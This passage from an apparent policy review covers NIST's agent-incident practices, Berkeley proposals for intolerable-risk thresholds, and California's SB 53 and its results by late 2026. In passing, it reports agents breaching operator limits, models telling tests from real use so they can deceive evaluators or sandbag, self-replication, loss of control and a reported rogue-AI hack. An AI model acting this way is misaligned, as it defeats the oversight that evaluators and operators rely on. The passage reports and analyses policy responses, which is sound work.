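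NIST's more recent documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the new term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Despite the new name, the guidance is not limited to systems more intelligent than people.

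The most concrete result is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It deals with incidents in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. It treats the case differently if an outside attacker has tricked the agent. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

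Several of the practices the agencies recommend resemble those in the Berkeley profile, including restricting agents' access, monitoring them, preparing ways to stop them quickly and learning from near misses. But least privilege and incident drills were established cybersecurity practices long before either document, and the agencies explicitly built on NIST's cybersecurity guidance, so they could have arrived at these recommendations without the profile. The agencies give more detail than the profile on some points, such as how to define an incident, but less attention to the duties of buyers and ordinary users.

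Other parts of NIST's work are at earlier stages. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published in late October, is the second post in a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. In early November, NIST announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and listed an update of its incident-response guidelines as future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until December 18.

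The NIST AI RMF remains part of this program. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists the framework and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The incident practices, identity work and draft taxonomy each address part of managing agents, whereas the Berkeley profile organizes its advice around the framework's four functions. A company that already uses the framework can therefore add the Berkeley guidance to its process and consult the newer NIST documents for detail on incidents and attacks.

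## Company accountability through risk thresholds and California's SB 53

The general-purpose AI profile recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk but leaves them to choose the limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, February 2025), which Newman wrote with four colleagues at the Initiative, is more specific. It proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to job losses. Newman is listed last, so the arguments are the team's.

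They were responding to a promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would also work on thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

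A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. It is a rough proxy for danger because more computing power has so far tended to produce more capable models, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But better data or training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. Raman and colleagues would therefore use compute only to select models for closer study.

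A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Most company frameworks use these thresholds because developers can test a model's abilities before release.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Raman and colleagues recommend using several kinds of measure together because none is reliable alone.

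### Safety margins and base cases

The paper's most precise thresholds are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To apply them, a developer can run a human uplift study, in which one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet and another group also has the model. Experts score the plans. The model crosses the threshold if it raises the quality of the plans, or the attackers' estimated chance of success, by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of the attack. If plans made with the internet alone average 30 out of 100, the threshold is 55.

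The authors set this limit well below the point at which a novice performs as well as an expert, which Anthropic had used as its "red line". They wanted a safety margin because tests can miss a model's abilities and users can often get around safeguards or remove them with further training. The margin matters most for models with published weights, which the developer can't take back.

A single study also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a model raises scores by an average of 20 points, with a confidence interval from 12 to 28, and the threshold lies between 20 and 28. The authors would let a developer use either the average or the upper end of the interval, but they say that an interval overlapping the threshold calls for a larger study.

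The result also depends on the base case, which is what the developer compares the model with. Raman and colleagues favor comparing it with the internet and, for skilled attackers, specialist textbooks. They object to relying on comparisons with earlier models. If ten releases each added five points, no single release would look alarming, but the total increase would be 50 points.

### The misinformation case study

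Misinformation, which the authors define as false information that spreads without any intent to deceive, needs a different method because the danger depends heavily on where people use a model. A company that wanted to sell a language model as a medical adviser, for example, could follow their multi-step method.

The company would first look at why the model gives false answers. The model may invent facts, agree with users to please them, or fail to correct mistakes in their questions. The paper doesn't set limits on these faults directly. Some researchers consider invented facts unavoidable, and agreeableness is useful in some products.

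Next, the company would measure how confident the model is in its answers and whether that confidence is justified. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The company would need to check this on medical questions, because a model that is well calibrated on general text may be overconfident on them. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still gets four in ten answers wrong.

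The company would then estimate how severe the harm from wrong answers could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people the answers would reach and how fast they would spread. Wrong answers about medicines could kill people even at an error rate that would be harmless in advice about house plants.

The last step is to set a tolerance for that use, drawing on standards in the same field. The authors cite a common benchmark of 95% reliability with 95% confidence for medical products, and a much stricter one of one failure in 100,000 for emergency injectors. If the model's uncertainty and the possible harm were both high, the authors would bar the sensitive use, but the developer could still work on the model and sell it for other purposes.

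These steps are sensible, but the threshold the authors propose at the end is weak. A model crosses it when its misinformation is "causing immediate severe harms" that faster spread could make worse. By then people have already been hurt, but the authors say thresholds should prevent harm. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that misinformation caused a particular harm.

### From misuse to discrimination and job losses

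The case studies were new in the final text. After a roundtable at Berkeley, the team had published a first draft in November 2024, with Barrett as lead author and Newman second. That draft covered dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After a workshop in December and comments by email, the team extended the paper to harms from a model's flaws or its widespread use, including discrimination and economic disruption.

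The authors had come to think the most likely serious harms would build up gradually, as organizations adopted AI in critical areas. They also thought a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities distracted from present harms and let companies avoid responsibility for long-term ones.

The industry's argument for a shorter list, given in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), is that many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and their frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe ones, where conventional methods may not be enough. This would answer the Berkeley team's concern only if the other policies also contained limits that could stop a release.

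Discrimination is fairly easy to test for. The paper suggests comparing outcomes between groups, where a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7, which is outside that range. But the threshold refers to "acceptable industry standards" for fairness, which leaves part of the decision to the industry.

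The threshold for economic disruption is much harder to use. A model crosses it if it can displace many jobs when no measures such as a basic income are in place, leaving large groups of people with no way to support themselves. A developer can't tell before release whether a model crosses this threshold, because that depends on what governments and employers do afterward.

### Thresholds without red lines

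Raman and colleagues write that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes". This is consistent with recommending thresholds if a red line marks the outcome to avoid and a threshold gives earlier warning of it. For example, they say a model's ability to copy itself could be a red line, with the threshold set several levels before it. But their table of recommendations lists self-replication itself as a threshold, which removes the early warning.

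Crossing a threshold sometimes calls only for stronger precautions, not for stopping. The authors are firmest about models that might deceive their evaluators. If a model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), they want the developer to stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that it is safe. They have little confidence in the exact figure because a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random.

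Newman and her co-authors leave some thresholds blank, such as an "x%" increase in the reach of misinformation. They want governments to decide how much harm society should accept. That is a reasonable position for five researchers, but companies will set these thresholds themselves until governments do.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues argue for stating the acceptable risk directly. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply. The Berkeley team replies that estimates for rare disasters are too uncertain to give a clear line. It cites a study estimating that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. A regulator that set the limit at once in 2,000 years could not tell from that estimate whether laboratories met it.

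Capability thresholds avoid this calculation but still depend on a judgment about risk. Anyone who chooses a limit of 25 points rather than 10 is making assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This approach makes the choice of 25 points easier to question and is closer to the Berkeley team's than their reply suggests.

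How much risk to accept was still unsettled a year later. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed it among the open problems and deliberately proposed no solutions. Newman was one of the paper's many authors, who need not endorse everything in it. They distinguish a lack of scientific consensus from conflicts with established risk management and from failures to carry out agreed practices. Better experiments could help answer scientific questions, such as how much a model helps an attacker, but could not settle how much extra danger the public should bear.

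Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI systems or how to set them. They published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

### Who should be able to say no

Newman answered more directly in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article she wrote with four co-authors for Tech Policy Press in June. They argued that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They wanted governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds and test models against them. They doubted the independence of industry groups that get nearly all their money from leading developers.

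The best example Newman and her co-authors gave was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had reported that the model passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that the company was speeding up its precautions. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response.

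The safety margin in this example also worked as intended, since the warning gave Google time to prepare. But the public knew about the warning only because Google chose to publish it. The article compares AI with food and medicines, where independent bodies decide what is safe, but it doesn't specify who should have the legal power to block an AI release.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislators chose a milder approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" policy. The group reportedly listed Newman as a reviewer of the draft, which does not mean she agreed with it or shaped it.

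SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, put some of the group's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, sets out the main duties:

- Large developers must publish a safety framework, including their own capability thresholds, and follow it.
- With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
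- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
- They must not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident and no threshold at which a company must withhold a model, so a company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it complies with the law.

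The definition also excludes information that people could already find in a similar form, unless the other source is an AI model of this kind. This matches the Berkeley team's view that a model's dangers should not be excused because an earlier model has them too. However, the law counts only single incidents, so it leaves out the gradual harms that the team had added to its final paper.

### Newman's support for the bill

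Newman supported the bill in September 2025, while it awaited the governor's decision. Her statement appears in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, which notes that she spoke in a personal capacity. She said SB 53 would build on companies' voluntary commitments and produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner".

This was a modest claim, and less than she and her co-authors had asked for in June. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. Contractors also lost whistleblower protection, so the law doesn't protect the outside testers and auditors who might be the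 first to see a problem. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell questioned how much protection remained.

There is no known legislative testimony by Newman on SB 53. She does not appear in CalMatters' transcript of the bill's Assembly hearing on September 11, 2025, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Steve Newman, who spoke at a Senate hearing on the bill and appears in Wiener's press release, is a different person, a software entrepreneur. The University of California registered support for the bill, but the list of supporters does not include the Center or the Initiative.

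### Paperwork and harm

The tech trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). Other business groups complained that a company could owe $1 million for a clerical error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

This is largely accurate as a description. The state can fine a company for a missing report even if nobody has been hurt, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. But a law against catastrophes would do little good if it applied only after one had happened, and outsiders need documents to check whether a company keeps its promises. The objection is more convincing when it concerns quality, because a careful company could be fined for a late report while a careless one could avoid a fine by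 publishing a complete but weak framework.

### Results by late 2026

The duties took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Almost a year later, there is little evidence of what the incident reports contain. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, as are the summaries that companies send the state about risks from models they use internally. The public information that Newman expected therefore comes mostly from the companies' own frameworks and model reports.

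SB 53 did not apply in its first major test, a hack involving OpenAI. Pho (2026) reported this in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, along with Wiener's view that the gap was a mistake. The bill's late amendments may explain the gap, because they narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone is killed or injured. A break-in that injures nobody can still be an early sign of danger, and Newman hoped the law would bring such signs to light.

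Some of the pressure for a stronger law now comes from the industry. In 2025 OpenAI warned legislators against creating an AI version of California's environmental review law, which critics blame for long legal delays. In August 2026 it said they should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

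California is still deciding how to put its law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report by Madkour, Ziosi and 11 others, considers those choices and their effects outside the state. Eight days after it appeared, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

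California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of incidents starting in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The summaries will combine the reports and leave out names, so they may show how often incidents happen but not which companies had them.
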